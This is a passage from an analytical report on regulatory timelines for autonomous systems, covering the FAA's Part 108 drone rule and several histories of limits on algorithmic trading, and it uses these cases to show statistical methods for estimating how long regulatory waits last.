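Part 108 is the general rule that would make most BVLOS waivers unnecessary. Under the proposed version, the FAA would approve a company and then let it fly many routes without further approval. According to the FAA's fact sheet, lower-risk work would need a permit and higher-risk work a certificate. Some aircraft could weigh up to 1,320 pounds including their load. They would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate, because manufacturers would test them against FAA-accepted industry standards.

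The proposal sorts the ground below into five categories by population density. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a permit would be enough for flights over the three least crowded categories, while the other two would require a certificate. Nobody could fly over large open-air gatherings such as concerts. Individual pilots would not need a license. The company operating the drones would train its own staff and appoint supervisors, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. A companion rule, Part 146, would cover the data services that help keep drones apart.

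The FAA began work on the rule in 2021. An advisory committee that included Amazon and Wing, a drone delivery company, made 70 recommendations in March 2022. In section 930 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of May 16, 2024, Congress gave the agency four months to publish a proposal and 16 months after publication to issue a final rule.

A draft reached the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews major regulations, in late 2024. OIRA sent it back before President Biden left office, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*, and received it again in May 2025. In June President Trump ordered the FAA to publish it within 30 days.

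| Deadline | Set by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal by September 16, 2024 | Section 930 | Published August 7, 2025, 325 days late |
| Proposal by July 6, 2025 | Executive order | Published 32 days late |
| Final rule by February 1, 2026 | Executive order | Missed |
| Final rule by December 7, 2026 | Section 930 | Missed |

The draft was already at OIRA when Trump signed the executive order, so the order may have had less effect, relative to the law, than it appears to. Section 930 set the deadline for the final rule at 16 months after the proposal's publication, so the late proposal also pushed back that deadline. If the FAA had published the proposal on time, its final rule would have been due in January 2026. Forecasters can use a record of missed deadlines like this one to correct their forecasts.

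The first comment period closed on October 6, 2025. *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (DLA Piper, 2025) reports more than 3,000 comments, but the official record (FAA, 2025) lists 1,025,014. Neither source explains the gap, so the number of comments is a poor measure of controversy here.

In January 2026 the FAA reopened comments on two linked topics, right of way and the equipment aircraft use to broadcast their positions. It refused to extend the new comment period past February 11, according to PolicyRisk (2026). The president's February 1 deadline fell within that period, so readers of the notice could tell that the FAA would miss it.

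The FAA sent the final rule to OIRA on July 10, 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). It was still at OIRA on the morning of December 8, the day after the last deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

Companies will need permits or certificates under the new system, so routine flights will not begin as soon as the final rule is published. AUVSI wants the rule to specify how holders of existing waivers will move to the new system. In Aviation Week's *Waypoint*, industry officials call the rule a starting point for commercial growth.

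### Who gives way

Under Part 107, a drone must yield to all other aircraft. The proposal would give a Part 108 drone right of way over a crewed aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position. Most aircraft that broadcast use a system called ADS-B Out. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, for the airspace around busier airports, and for the most densely populated areas. Drones would need equipment to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting only in the airspace around busier airports and over the most densely populated areas.

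Drone companies argue that ADS-B is the best tool available. One told GAO that its drones could detect a broadcasting aircraft a few miles away, leaving plenty of time to turn. Other sensors do worse because microphones pick up wind and traffic, and cameras confuse aircraft with birds. Extra equipment also makes a drone heavier and so more dangerous in a collision. Some manufacturers would prefer that more crewed aircraft broadcast their positions. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out for all flights below 500 feet, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*.

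AOPA, which represents private pilots, wants to keep the present system, in which right of way depends on how easily each aircraft can maneuver. It also wants every BVLOS drone to be able to detect and avoid all aircraft, whether or not they broadcast their position. Gliders and some other light aircraft have no electrical system to power ADS-B Out, and some pilots who could install it object to being tracked. Crop-dusting pilots have the most direct stake because they work close to the ground. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents them, warned in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many provisions would "severely endanger" low-flying crewed aircraft.

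The pilots have the better argument about rural areas. Population density helps estimate how many people a falling drone might hit, but as CSIS points out, it is a poor guide to how many aircraft are nearby. Crop dusters work over thinly populated farmland, where the proposal's requirements for drones are least strict. Pilots also cannot easily yield to a small drone that is hard to see. The FAA raised a similar objection to the advisory committee's version of the idea, telling GAO that some low-flying aircraft might be unable to give way.

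The FAA's solution is a cheap portable beacon that would work in any aircraft and preserve its right of way. The agency has tested prototypes, but the signal is weaker in some cockpit positions. The solution also depends largely on whether companies will make the beacon. The FAA already has a standard for another simple beacon, but no manufacturer has produced one, partly because of cost.

DroneXL (2026) blames this dispute for the delay to the final rule. The January notice supports that view, since it covered only these topics. The notice does not explain the rule's five months at OIRA, and the text under review there is not public.

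### Restrictions that moved the other way

Drone operators also faced new limits in 2026. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve a drone's radio before the drone can be sold, added foreign-made drones and key components to its list of equipment that poses a national security risk. This blocked approval of new foreign models, with some exemptions. Owners could keep flying the drones they had, and shops could keep selling models that had already been approved.

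The proposed Part 108 may go further, because it would require an agreement between the United States and the country where a drone was made. Critics call this requirement a backdoor ban on Chinese brands such as DJI. An operator could gain the right to fly drones out of sight but be unable to use its current drones for those flights.

The FAA can evidently be as slow to add a restriction as to remove one. Section 2209 of a 2016 law required it to let the owners of critical infrastructure, such as refineries, request limits on drones nearby. Daleo reported that the FAA's proposal reached OIRA only in May 2025, the same month as the resubmitted Part 108.

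Congress acted faster on enforcement. The Safer Skies Act, part of the defense law for 2026, gave state and local authorities powers against rogue drones that only a few federal agencies had previously held. The National Football League counted more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums in the 2023 season, up from a dozen in 2017. None of these measures revoked a BVLOS waiver, so they count as new restrictions rather than re-tightenings.

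### Europe's approach

The European Union has had a general legal route to BVLOS flight since its common drone rules took effect on December 31, 2020. The rules sort flights by risk, and low-risk flights within the pilot's sight need no prior approval. Most BVLOS flights fall into a middle category. For these, the operator assesses the danger to people below and to other aircraft, and the national authority approves the flights if the safeguards match the risk. Some standard types of flight need only a declaration from the operator, and experienced operators can earn the right to approve their own flights.

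Europe wrote its general rule years before the United States did, but many European operators still apply for approval case by case. A forecasting question about when a country "legalizes" BVLOS should specify whether an individual approval counts.

### The spells

These waits overlap, and nearly all depend on the same agency, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent cases. Waits that have not ended are counted up to December 8, 2026.

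| Spell | Who ends it | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law on drones to first exemption | FAA | February 2012 | September 2014 | 31 months |
| Law on drones to general rule for flights within sight | FAA | February 2012 | June 2016 | 52 months |
| Part 107 to general permission to fly over people | FAA | June 2016 | January 2021 | 55 months |
| Part 107 to general permission to fly BVLOS | FAA, after OIRA review | June 2016 | Open | More than 10 years (censored) |
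| Air carrier certificate for drone delivery, early cases | FAA | Application | Certificate | 2.5 years on average |
| Air carrier certificate for drone delivery, later cases | FAA | Application | Certificate | 6 to 8 months |
| Advisory committee to BVLOS proposal | FAA, after OIRA review | June 2021 | August 7, 2025 | 50 months |
| Section 930 to BVLOS proposal | FAA, after OIRA review | May 16, 2024 | August 7, 2025 | 448 days |
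| BVLOS proposal to final rule | FAA, after OIRA review | August 7, 2025 | Open | At least 488 days (censored) |
| Review of the resubmitted proposal | OIRA | May 2025 | By August 7, 2025 | About 3 months at most |
| Review of the final rule | OIRA | July 10, 2026 | Open | At least 151 days (censored) |

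## The third history: limits on algorithmic trading

Unlike robotaxi companies and drone operators, trading firms mostly did not need permission before they could start. When US stock exchanges began accepting orders by computer, no regulator required a permit for the program that produced them, and authorities added most of the limits later, after something had gone wrong. This history therefore shows how quickly a failure leads to a limit and how long the limit lasts, but it includes few waits for a first permission. Of the limits that authorities removed, one lasted six months and another 69 years. They have removed almost none of those added since 2010.

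### The curb on program trading

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. Many people blamed index arbitrage, a kind of computer-driven "program trading". An index arbitrageur compares the price of a basket of shares with that of a futures contract on the same shares, then sells whichever is more expensive and buys the other. In a falling market, the arbitrageur may sell millions of shares very quickly.

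On January 14, 1988, 87 days after the crash, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) asked its members not to send index arbitrage orders through its automated order system once the Dow had moved 75 points in a day. Critics thought the threshold was too high to matter. With Congress considering its own action, the exchange's board lowered it to 50 points on February 4. The Dow had moved that far 23 times in the previous 13 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Votes to Tighten Program Trading Rules* (1988). In April, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved the curb as Rule 80A for a six-month trial.

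This first "collar" was easy to get around, because traders could give their orders to brokers on the exchange floor with a delay of only a few minutes. By July the market had strengthened and reform had lost momentum. "There's no cheering squad for the collar," a former board member said in the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Expected to Phase Out Its Rule to Curb Program Trading*. Because the trial had an end date, the exchange could relax the limit by letting it lapse, which it did on the anniversary of the crash. Officials called the timing a coincidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE 'Collar' on Program Trading to End on Oct. 19*.

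A milder measure, the "sidecar", replaced it. When S&P 500 futures fell 12 points, the exchange held program orders in a separate file for five minutes.

On October 13, 1989, the Dow fell nearly 200 points, and few of the new safeguards were triggered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *THE COLLAPSE ON WALL STREET*. The public was outraged, and the NYSE proposed a second collar the following February. WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition* reported that most comment letters opposed it. The SEC approved it anyway on July 30, 1990, 290 days after the drop, and made it permanent in October 1991.

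The second collar applied to floor brokers too. It allowed index arbitrage only if it didn't push prices further in the direction they were already going. If the Dow was down 50 points, arbitrageurs could sell a share only when its latest price change had been upward. If the Dow was up 50 points, they could buy only after a downward change. The collar was lifted once the Dow was within 25 points of the previous day's close.

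### A fixed number in a rising market

The 50-point threshold was between 2.3% and 2.7% of the Dow in 1988 but only about 0.6% by early 1998, according to a staff report from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998). The NYSE's first proposal had included a way to adjust the threshold, but the exchange never raised it. The collar came on 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, when it averaged more than once per trading day. Rule 80A had become much stricter without anyone deciding to tighten it. Any limit written as a fixed amount can change in effect this way, and a dataset of dated decisions will not record the change.

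The first problem arose with a related rule, which since 1988 had required all US stock markets to halt together if the Dow fell by a set number of points. The rule first halted trading on October 27, 1997, after a fall of only 4.5%, and a second halt that day closed the markets early. The Working Group's staff found no sign of a breakdown that would have justified stopping trading. After the halts, the SEC took 164 days to approve much wider triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%.

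In May 1998 the Working Group's members wrote to the NYSE urging it to revise Rule 80A as well. The exchange proposed setting the trigger at 2% of the Dow, recalculated every quarter, and eliminating the sidecar. One investment firm warned that more arbitrage would make prices less stable. The SEC approved both changes on February 11, 1999, 280 days after the letter. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (1999) estimates that a 2% trigger would have activated the collar 42 times in 1998 instead of 366. In the same order, the SEC questioned whether any curb on index arbitrage still made sense.

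Researchers had already studied that question. *Another Day, Another Collar* (Overdahl and McMillan, 1997) compared 39 occasions when the collar came on with 27 earlier days when the Dow had moved as far without one. Index arbitrage fell to less than a third of the expected level, but the gap between buying and selling prices, a measure of trading costs, did not change. The Working Group's staff reviewed four studies, including this one, and found at most weak to moderate effects on volatility.

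The NYSE nevertheless kept the collar for more than eight years after the SEC's order, until October 25, 2007. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2007) gives the exchange's reasons for removing it. In the exchange's view, the collar neither restrained volatility nor added to it, and markets were as likely to reverse direction without it. The collar also covered only one strategy, although traders had developed many others in the previous 20 years, and regulators had just abolished a similar restriction on short sales.

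Only the last of these reasons was new. A plausible explanation for the delay is that the looser collar rarely bothered anyone, since it came on only once in 2004 and 2005 combined. The SEC let the removal take effect as soon as the exchange filed it, more than nine years after the Working Group's letter. The exchange could have filed at almost any time, so knowing what it wanted would have helped a forecaster more than knowing how fast the SEC worked.

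### An experiment with short sales

A short seller sells borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. From 1938, a federal rule generally barred short sales of exchange-listed shares while their price was falling. Nasdaq shares had a similar price test from 1994. These tests applied whether a person or a program placed the order, so they did not specifically target autonomous systems. They matter here because the SEC ran a controlled experiment before removing them, which regulators seldom do.

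The experiment was part of a set of rules called Regulation SHO. SEC staff took the Russell 3000, an index covering most of the US stock market by value, sorted its companies by exchange and trading volume, and exempted every third one from the price tests. The rest served as controls. The SEC delayed the start until May 2, 2005 so firms could change their systems, and later moved the end from April 2006 to August 2007 while staff finished their analysis, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Regulation SHO and Rule 10a-1* (2006).

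The SEC's *Economic Analysis of the Short Sale Price Restrictions* (2007) compares 943 stocks freed from the restrictions with 1,890 controls, from four months before the change to six months after. Among exchange-listed stocks, short sales rose from 24.4% to 26.3% of trading volume in the freed group and stayed near 24% in the controls. The total number of shares sold short and not yet bought back did not differ between the groups. Prices moved more within five-minute periods, mainly in small stocks, but daily volatility did not change on average. On the first day, the freed exchange-listed stocks returned 0.24 percentage points less than the controls, but the gap did not last.

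The staff also looked for "bear raids", in which short sellers drive a price below its true value. Sudden price falls that quickly reversed were more common in the freed stocks, but so were sudden rises that did the same, which short sellers would have no reason to cause. Two other tests also found no evidence of bear raids.

At an SEC roundtable on the results, nine of the 12 outside experts supported removing the tests and the other three gave no direct opinion (SEC 2006). *It's SHO Time!*, an independent analysis by Diether, Lee and Werner (2007), also found only limited effects on the market. The SEC voted to repeal the tests on June 13, 2007, 772 days after the trial began.

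The financial crisis began that summer, and some critics blamed the repeal for making it worse. By December 2008 SEC economists were studying a possible new test to help the chairman respond to questions from members of Congress (Aromi and Caglio, 2008, *Analysis of a short sale price test*). On February 24, 2010 the SEC voted 3 to 2 to bring back a narrower limit. If a share falls 10% from the previous day's close, then for the rest of that day and all of the next, short sellers may sell only at a price above the best current bid.

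The full relaxation had lasted 32 months. *Review of the Policy Debate over Short Sale Regulation* (McCaffrey, 2010) relates the dispute to the wider problem of how public perceptions of risk affect the regulation of complex markets. The experiment took place in fairly calm markets, so it could not show what short sellers would do in a panic. SEC staff had also warned that manipulators might behave well during a trial because they expected closer scrutiny. The results were a good basis for predicting whether the SEC would lift the tests, but not whether it would reinstate them after a crisis.

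### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow fell to almost 1,000 points below its opening level, much of that within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the plunge to an already nervous market and one large order. A fund had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. As other programs traded the contracts back and forth, volume rose and the algorithm sold faster.

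Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock-trading firms, had a different kind of failure on August 1, 2012. Its technicians had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, an obsolete function started up and kept sending orders without tracking whether earlier ones had been filled. Knight traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes, and it lost more than $460 million.

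| Limit | What it does | Event | Days from event to adoption | Days until it applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock pauses | Stopped trading in a large company's shares for five minutes after a 10% move within five minutes | Flash crash | 35 | About 40 |
| Market Access Rule | Makes brokers check every order before it reaches an exchange, and block those that look mistaken or exceed a preset credit limit | Flash crash | 181 | 434 |
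| Price bands, known as limit up-limit down | Prevent trades too far from a share's average price over the past five minutes, and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band | Flash crash | 756 | 1,068 |
| Tighter market-wide halts | Stop all share trading after falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 | Flash crash | 756 | 1,068 |
| Regulation SCI | Makes exchanges, clearing houses and other key trading systems test their technology, plan for breakdowns and report failures | Knight Capital | 840 | 1,189 |

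The single-stock pauses came quickly because they were a narrow trial that the exchanges could run themselves. The price bands that later replaced them also began as a trial, which the SEC kept extending until it made the bands permanent in 2019. The first collar on program trading shows that such trials do not always become permanent.

The 181 days for the Market Access Rule are a misleading measure of how fast the SEC responds to an accident. The SEC had proposed the rule in January 2010, more than three months before the flash crash, because some brokers were letting customers send orders to exchanges with no checks. The crash may have sped up the final vote, but a forecaster who measures only from accident to rule will overestimate its effect.

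The SEC loosened the triggers for market-wide halts in 1998 and tightened them in 2012, after the flash crash failed to set them off.

Knight's collapse did not lead to a new limit on firms like Knight. The Market Access Rule already applied to the company, and in October 2013 the SEC fined it $12 million for breaking the rule. Regulation SCI, which also responded to technical failures at exchanges that year, does not cover ordinary brokers. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

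### The futures rule that never took effect

In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required firms trading with algorithms on their own account to register and would have set standards for risk controls, according to Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020). The most disputed part would have given the agency access to a firm's source code without a subpoena. The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016, but the industry still objected.

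On June 25, 2020, 1,652 days after publishing the proposal, the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to withdraw it. FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) reports that they voted 4 to 1 the same day to propose a set of broad principles instead. The CFTC published the final version 200 days later as *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021). It requires exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, to run their own checks on orders, and to tell the CFTC promptly about serious disruptions. The law firm Davis Polk (2020) saw similarities between the principles and parts of the Market Access Rule and Regulation SCI.

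The withdrawal does not count as a relaxation, because Regulation AT never restricted anyone. It did leave the details to the exchanges.

### Europe, China and India

The European Union has regulated algorithmic trading under one law, MiFID II, since January 3, 2018. Firms must notify their national regulator, test their algorithms and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Exchanges must be able to halt trading and must limit how many orders a firm sends for each trade it completes.

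China's limits are newer. In February 2024 the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges barred Lingjun, a fund manager that uses algorithms, from trading for three days after it sold about 2.6 billion yuan of shares within a minute. The national regulator issued general rules on program trading that May. The rules took effect on October 8 and require traders to report their programs before using them. Under the exchanges' detailed rules, in force since July 2025, an account that sends or cancels 300 orders in a second, or 20,000 in a day, counts as high-frequency and faces closer supervision. As with the Market Access Rule, work on the rules had begun before the incident, since the exchanges had started requiring reports in 2023.

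India's regulator, SEBI, gave ordinary investors a recognized but restricted way to trade by algorithm. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) makes brokers responsible for the security of the connections their clients' programs use. A provider that does not disclose how its algorithm works must register as a research analyst. Brokers also need an exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer, according to Taxmann's *SEBI Proposes a Framework to Facilitate Safer Participation of Retail Investors* (2025). The exchanges exempt investors who write their own programs from registration if they send no more than ten orders a second.

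SEBI issued the framework on February 4, 2025 and planned to apply it from August 1. Brokers and software vendors asked for more time, and SEBI postponed full application twice, to April 1, 2026, 243 days after the original date (SEBI, 2025). Brokers that missed the interim deadlines could not take on new retail clients for algorithmic trading from January 5, 2026.

India's rules were still changing in late 2026. In November the National Stock Exchange tightened its rules on the fixed internet addresses that retail traders' programs must use, according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026). SEBI was also preparing guidelines for AI in capital markets, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026).

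### The spells

Rule 80A and the old price tests restricted a whole kind of trade, so traders had a reason to campaign against them. Most of the surviving limits either require checks on orders and systems or apply only when prices move violently. Firms have less to gain from removing these limits, which may be why they last. But Rule 80A doesn't fully fit this explanation, because after 1999 it too applied only on days of large price moves, and the NYSE still removed it.

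| Spell | Who ended it | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collar, approval to lapse | NYSE | April 19, 1988 | October 19, 1988 | 183 days |
| Sidecar, introduction to removal | NYSE, with SEC approval | October 1988 | February 11, 1999 | About 10 years 4 months |
| Second collar, approval to looser trigger | NYSE, with SEC approval | July 30, 1990 | February 11, 1999 | 8 years 6 months |
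| Second collar, approval to removal | NYSE | July 30, 1990 | October 25, 2007 | About 17 years 3 months |
| Market-wide halt, first use to wider triggers | Exchanges, with SEC approval | October 27, 1997 | April 9, 1998 | 164 days |
| Short-sale price test, introduction to repeal | SEC | 1938 | June 13, 2007 | About 69 years |
| Short-sale experiment, start to repeal of the tests | SEC | May 2, 2005 | June 13, 2007 | 772 days |
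| Repeal of the price tests to partial return (a re-tightening) | SEC | June 13, 2007 | February 24, 2010 | 987 days |
| Regulation AT, proposal to withdrawal (never in force) | CFTC | December 17, 2015 | June 25, 2020 | 1,652 days |

The limits below have never been lifted. Their ages are censored spells, counted to the end of 2025.

| Limit | Authority | Applied from | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|---|
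| Short-sale limit after a 10% fall | SEC | February 28, 2011 | 14 years 10 months |
| Market Access Rule | SEC | July 14, 2011 | 14 years 5 months |
| Price bands and tighter market-wide halts | Exchanges and SEC | April 8, 2013 | 12 years 8 months |
| Regulation SCI | SEC | November 3, 2015 | 10 years 1 month |
| MiFID II rules on algorithms | European Union | January 3, 2018 | 7 years 11 months |
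| Electronic trading principles | CFTC | January 11, 2021 | 4 years 11 months |
| General rules on program trading | China's securities regulator | October 8, 2024 | 1 year 2 months |
| Rules for retail algorithms | SEBI | October 1, 2025, for the first brokers | 3 months |

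## Estimating a base rate from the histories

A base rate is how often, or how fast, an event happened in a set of past cases, called the reference class. We can estimate one from the waits in all three histories, using a single formula to turn their dates into a probability. The choice of cases often changes the answer more than the choice of formula does, and many waits are never recorded.

### A constant rate

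The simplest model gives a wait the same chance of ending on each day that it lasts. That daily chance is the hazard rate, written λ. A wait then lasts longer than t days with probability exp(−λt), so

> P(relaxed within t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

The estimate of λ is the number of relaxations divided by the total waiting time across all cases. Censored waits add days to the total but don't count as relaxations. A finished wait of t days has likelihood λ·exp(−λt), because it lasted t days and then ended. A censored wait of t days has likelihood exp(−λt), because it is only known to have lasted that long. For d finished waits and T total days of waiting, the product of the likelihoods is λ^d·exp(−λT), which is largest when λ = d/T.

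The five imaginary companies used earlier to explain censoring waited a combined 74 months and received three permits, which gives a mean wait of about 25 months. Averaging only the finished waits gives 10 months.

The CPUC's four decisions on Waymo's driverless service took 241, 42, 54 and 198 days. Four approvals in 535 days give an approval rate λ of about 0.0075 per day, or a mean wait of 134 days. At that rate, the chance of approval within 90 days is 1 − exp(−90 × 4/535), or 49%.

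With only four cases, the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the mean wait runs from about 61 to 491 days, so the chance of a relaxation within 90 days could be anywhere from 17% to 77%. The ends of the interval are 2T/17.53 and 2T/2.18, where the divisors come from the chi-square distribution with 2d = 8 degrees of freedom. The interval also depends on whether observation stopped after a set number of events or at a set time, as Reliability Analytics, a site with tools for engineers, explains. With a set time, the lower end falls to 52 days.

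A forecaster who needs one number can average over the uncertainty in λ. If every order of magnitude for λ seems equally likely beforehand, the chance that a wait exceeds t is (T/(T + t))^d. This gives a 46% chance of approval within 90 days, slightly less than the earlier 49%.

A class with no relaxations still gives an upper limit on λ, which at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the total waiting time. By December 2026, the United States had gone ten and a half years since Part 107 without a general right to fly drones out of sight. Taken alone, that wait is consistent with up to a 25% chance of relaxation in any one year, so a single long wait is weak evidence that a restriction is permanent.

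### Which waits belong together

The commissioners had to vote on Waymo's first filing, while staff decided the other three. Dropping the first filing cuts the mean wait to 98 days and raises the 90-day chance to 60%. Adding Cruise's two waits, both of which ended in votes, lengthens the mean wait and lowers the 90-day chance.

| Reference class | Approvals | Days of waiting | Mean wait | 95% interval for the mean | Chance within 90 days |
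|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's four filings | 4 | 535 | 134 days | 61 to 491 | 49% |
| Staff decisions only | 3 | 294 | 98 days | 41 to 475 | 60% |
| Commissioners' votes only | 3 | 687 | 229 days | 95 to 1,110 | 32% |
| All six | 6 | 981 | 164 days | 84 to 446 | 42% |

All these intervals overlap, so the numbers alone do not prove that staff are faster. The better reason for separating the two groups is that a vote legally requires a published draft and at least 30 days of public review. The staff decisions are the best starting point for forecasting Waymo's next expansion. A company seeking its first paid driverless permit should expect a wait closer to the commissioners' times.

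A narrower class is more relevant but has fewer cases. Using only the 198-day wait to forecast another very large expansion would give almost no information about the range of possible outcomes, so it is usually better to keep all three staff decisions and adjust modestly for size.

### When the rate is not constant

The commissioners' 32% is too high because none of their three decisions took less than 209 days. A constant rate assumes the same chance of approval every day from the start, including days when the procedure makes approval practically impossible.

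The staff decisions have a smaller version of this problem. The formula gives an 18% chance of approval within the first 20 days, when people can still file protests. One remedy is to count the three waits from day 20, which shortens them to 22, 34 and 178 days. The chance of approval within 30 days of filing then falls from 26% to 12%, but the 90-day chance barely changes, from 60% to 59%. The constant rate is therefore acceptable for forecasts of three months but poor for forecasts of three weeks.

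STAT T&E COE, a US center that advises on testing methods, warns that assuming a constant failure rate rules out early failures, wear-out and improvement over time. The rate at which agencies grant permission can also change. If an agency quickly approves the easy applications, the approval rate falls because mostly hard ones remain. It may rise as a binding deadline approaches, or jump when an agency rewrites its procedures.

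Under a constant rate, time already spent waiting doesn't change the chance of approval. A letter that has been with CPUC staff for 200 days has the same 60% chance of approval in the next 90 days as a new one. That is hard to believe when staff must finish within 330 days.

A Kaplan–Meier curve avoids the assumption. It starts at 100% of cases still waiting, and each time a wait ends, its current value falls by the fraction of remaining cases that ended then. For Waymo's four filings, it drops to 75% on day 42, 50% on day 54, 25% on day 198 and zero on day 241. The curve gives a 50% chance of approval within either 90 or 150 days, while the formula gives 49% and 67%.

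The curve suits a class with a few dozen spells and a question whose time span is no longer than the longest wait in the data. A Weibull model can extend past that wait. It adds one parameter, the shape k, which lets the rate rise steadily (k above 1) or fall steadily (k below 1): P = 1 − exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, covers both the constant-rate and Weibull models. With only three or four spells, an estimate of k would be mostly noise, and knowing the procedure is more useful.

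### Petitions that ended without an answer

Every California application succeeded, so those waits are little help in studying censoring. A better test is the federal exemption from rules that require human controls such as a steering wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer a year. Cars that keep those controls don't need the exemption.

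News reports name five petitions. *US Agency Streamlining Self-Driving Car Exemption Reviews* (Shepardson, 2025) describes three that the companies withdrew before NHTSA decided. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* records the first successful petition, for a small delivery vehicle that carries no people. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) reports the second, which was Zoox's and the first for paid robotaxis.

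| Petitioner | Filed | End of the wait | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors | January 2018 | Withdrawn in 2020 | 24 to 35 months (censored) |
| Nuro | October 2018 | Granted in February 2020 | 16 months |
| Ford | July 2021 | Withdrawn in 2023 | 18 to 29 months (censored) |
| General Motors, second petition | 2022 | Withdrawn in October 2024 | 22 to 33 months (censored) |
| Zoox | August 2025 | Granted on July 29, 2026 | 11 to 12 months |

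The five petitions were pending for about 108 months in total, taking the middle of each range. Two were granted, which implies a mean wait of 54 months and about a 20% chance of a grant within a year. The two successful petitions took 14 months on average, so a forecast based only on them would underestimate the mean wait by a factor of about four.

The Kaplan–Meier curve gives a 20% chance of an exemption by 12 months and 40% by 16 months, compared with the formula's 26% at 16 months. The curve is flat after 16 months because nobody who waited longer got an exemption.

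Both methods assume that a withdrawal is unrelated to the petition's prospects. This is reasonable for Ford, which said it withdrew because it had closed its self-driving venture, but less clear for General Motors, which may have withdrawn partly because the agency was slow. A forecaster should also treat withdrawal as a second way for a wait to end. If grants and withdrawals each have a constant rate, the chance of a grant within five years is about 38%, compared with 67% if no company ever withdrew.

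The rate may also have changed. NHTSA said in June 2025 that it was streamlining its reviews, and Zoox filed two months later. The estimated mean wait using only the period since then is under a year, but it is based on one case and has a 95% interval from about 3 months to 38 years. A forecast should give the new procedure only partial credit on that evidence.

### Waits missing from the records

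Companies tend to file when they expect to succeed. Waymo, for example, went to the CPUC only after the DMV had approved each new area. The 60% chance of approval within 90 days therefore applies only to companies that have already filed. If a company has a 40% chance of filing by the end of March, its chance of approval by the end of June is at least 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, plus a little for later filings that are approved quickly.

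Some companies also avoid needing a permission by changing their design. A company that keeps the steering wheel in its robotaxi doesn't have to petition NHTSA, so the five petitions don't show how long such companies would have waited.

If nobody challenges a restriction, there is no filing to count from. The removal of the NYSE's second collar took effect as soon as the exchange filed it, so the wait was zero days counted from the filing and more than 17 years counted from the collar's approval. Counting from when a limit begins gives much lower rates. Authorities removed four of the trading limits in the third history over roughly 163 years of combined life, or about 2.4% a year. Without the short-sale rules, which also bound human traders, the rate is still under 4%. A forecaster should use this kind of rate until someone asks for a change, and a rate counted from filings after that.

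Famous cases are over-represented as well. Reporters follow Tesla's launches and the long fight over Part 108, but few of the FAA's thousand or so BVLOS waivers made the news. Long waits are also over-represented, because there are more days on which someone might notice them. A randomly chosen day of waiting from Waymo's CPUC filings would, on average, belong to a wait of 191 days, although the mean wait was 134. The best protection is to take every case from an official register, including refusals and withdrawals, before looking at how long each one took.

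### Promised dates

An announced schedule is evidence about a particular case, which a base rate lacks. Its value depends heavily on who announced it.

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2019: a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020 | Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, with nearly a dozen cars |
| Tesla, October 2025: 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year | In November, Musk spoke of doubling the fleet, to about 60 |
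| Tesla: robotaxis in six more cities by the end of 2025 | No service like Austin's in any of them by then |
| Waymo: Austin and Atlanta in 2025 | Both opened |
| Amazon, December 2013: drone delivery in perhaps four or five years | Deliveries to US customers began in late 2022, after nine years |
| US government, 2016: six-month reviews of exemption petitions | Nuro's took 16 months |

Fortune (2025) recalled Musk's million-car prediction shortly before the Austin launch. The review promise comes from Cheddar's *Nuro driverless delivery van gets first ever safety exemption from feds*. The other Tesla and Waymo promises come from roboticist Rodney Brooks's annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

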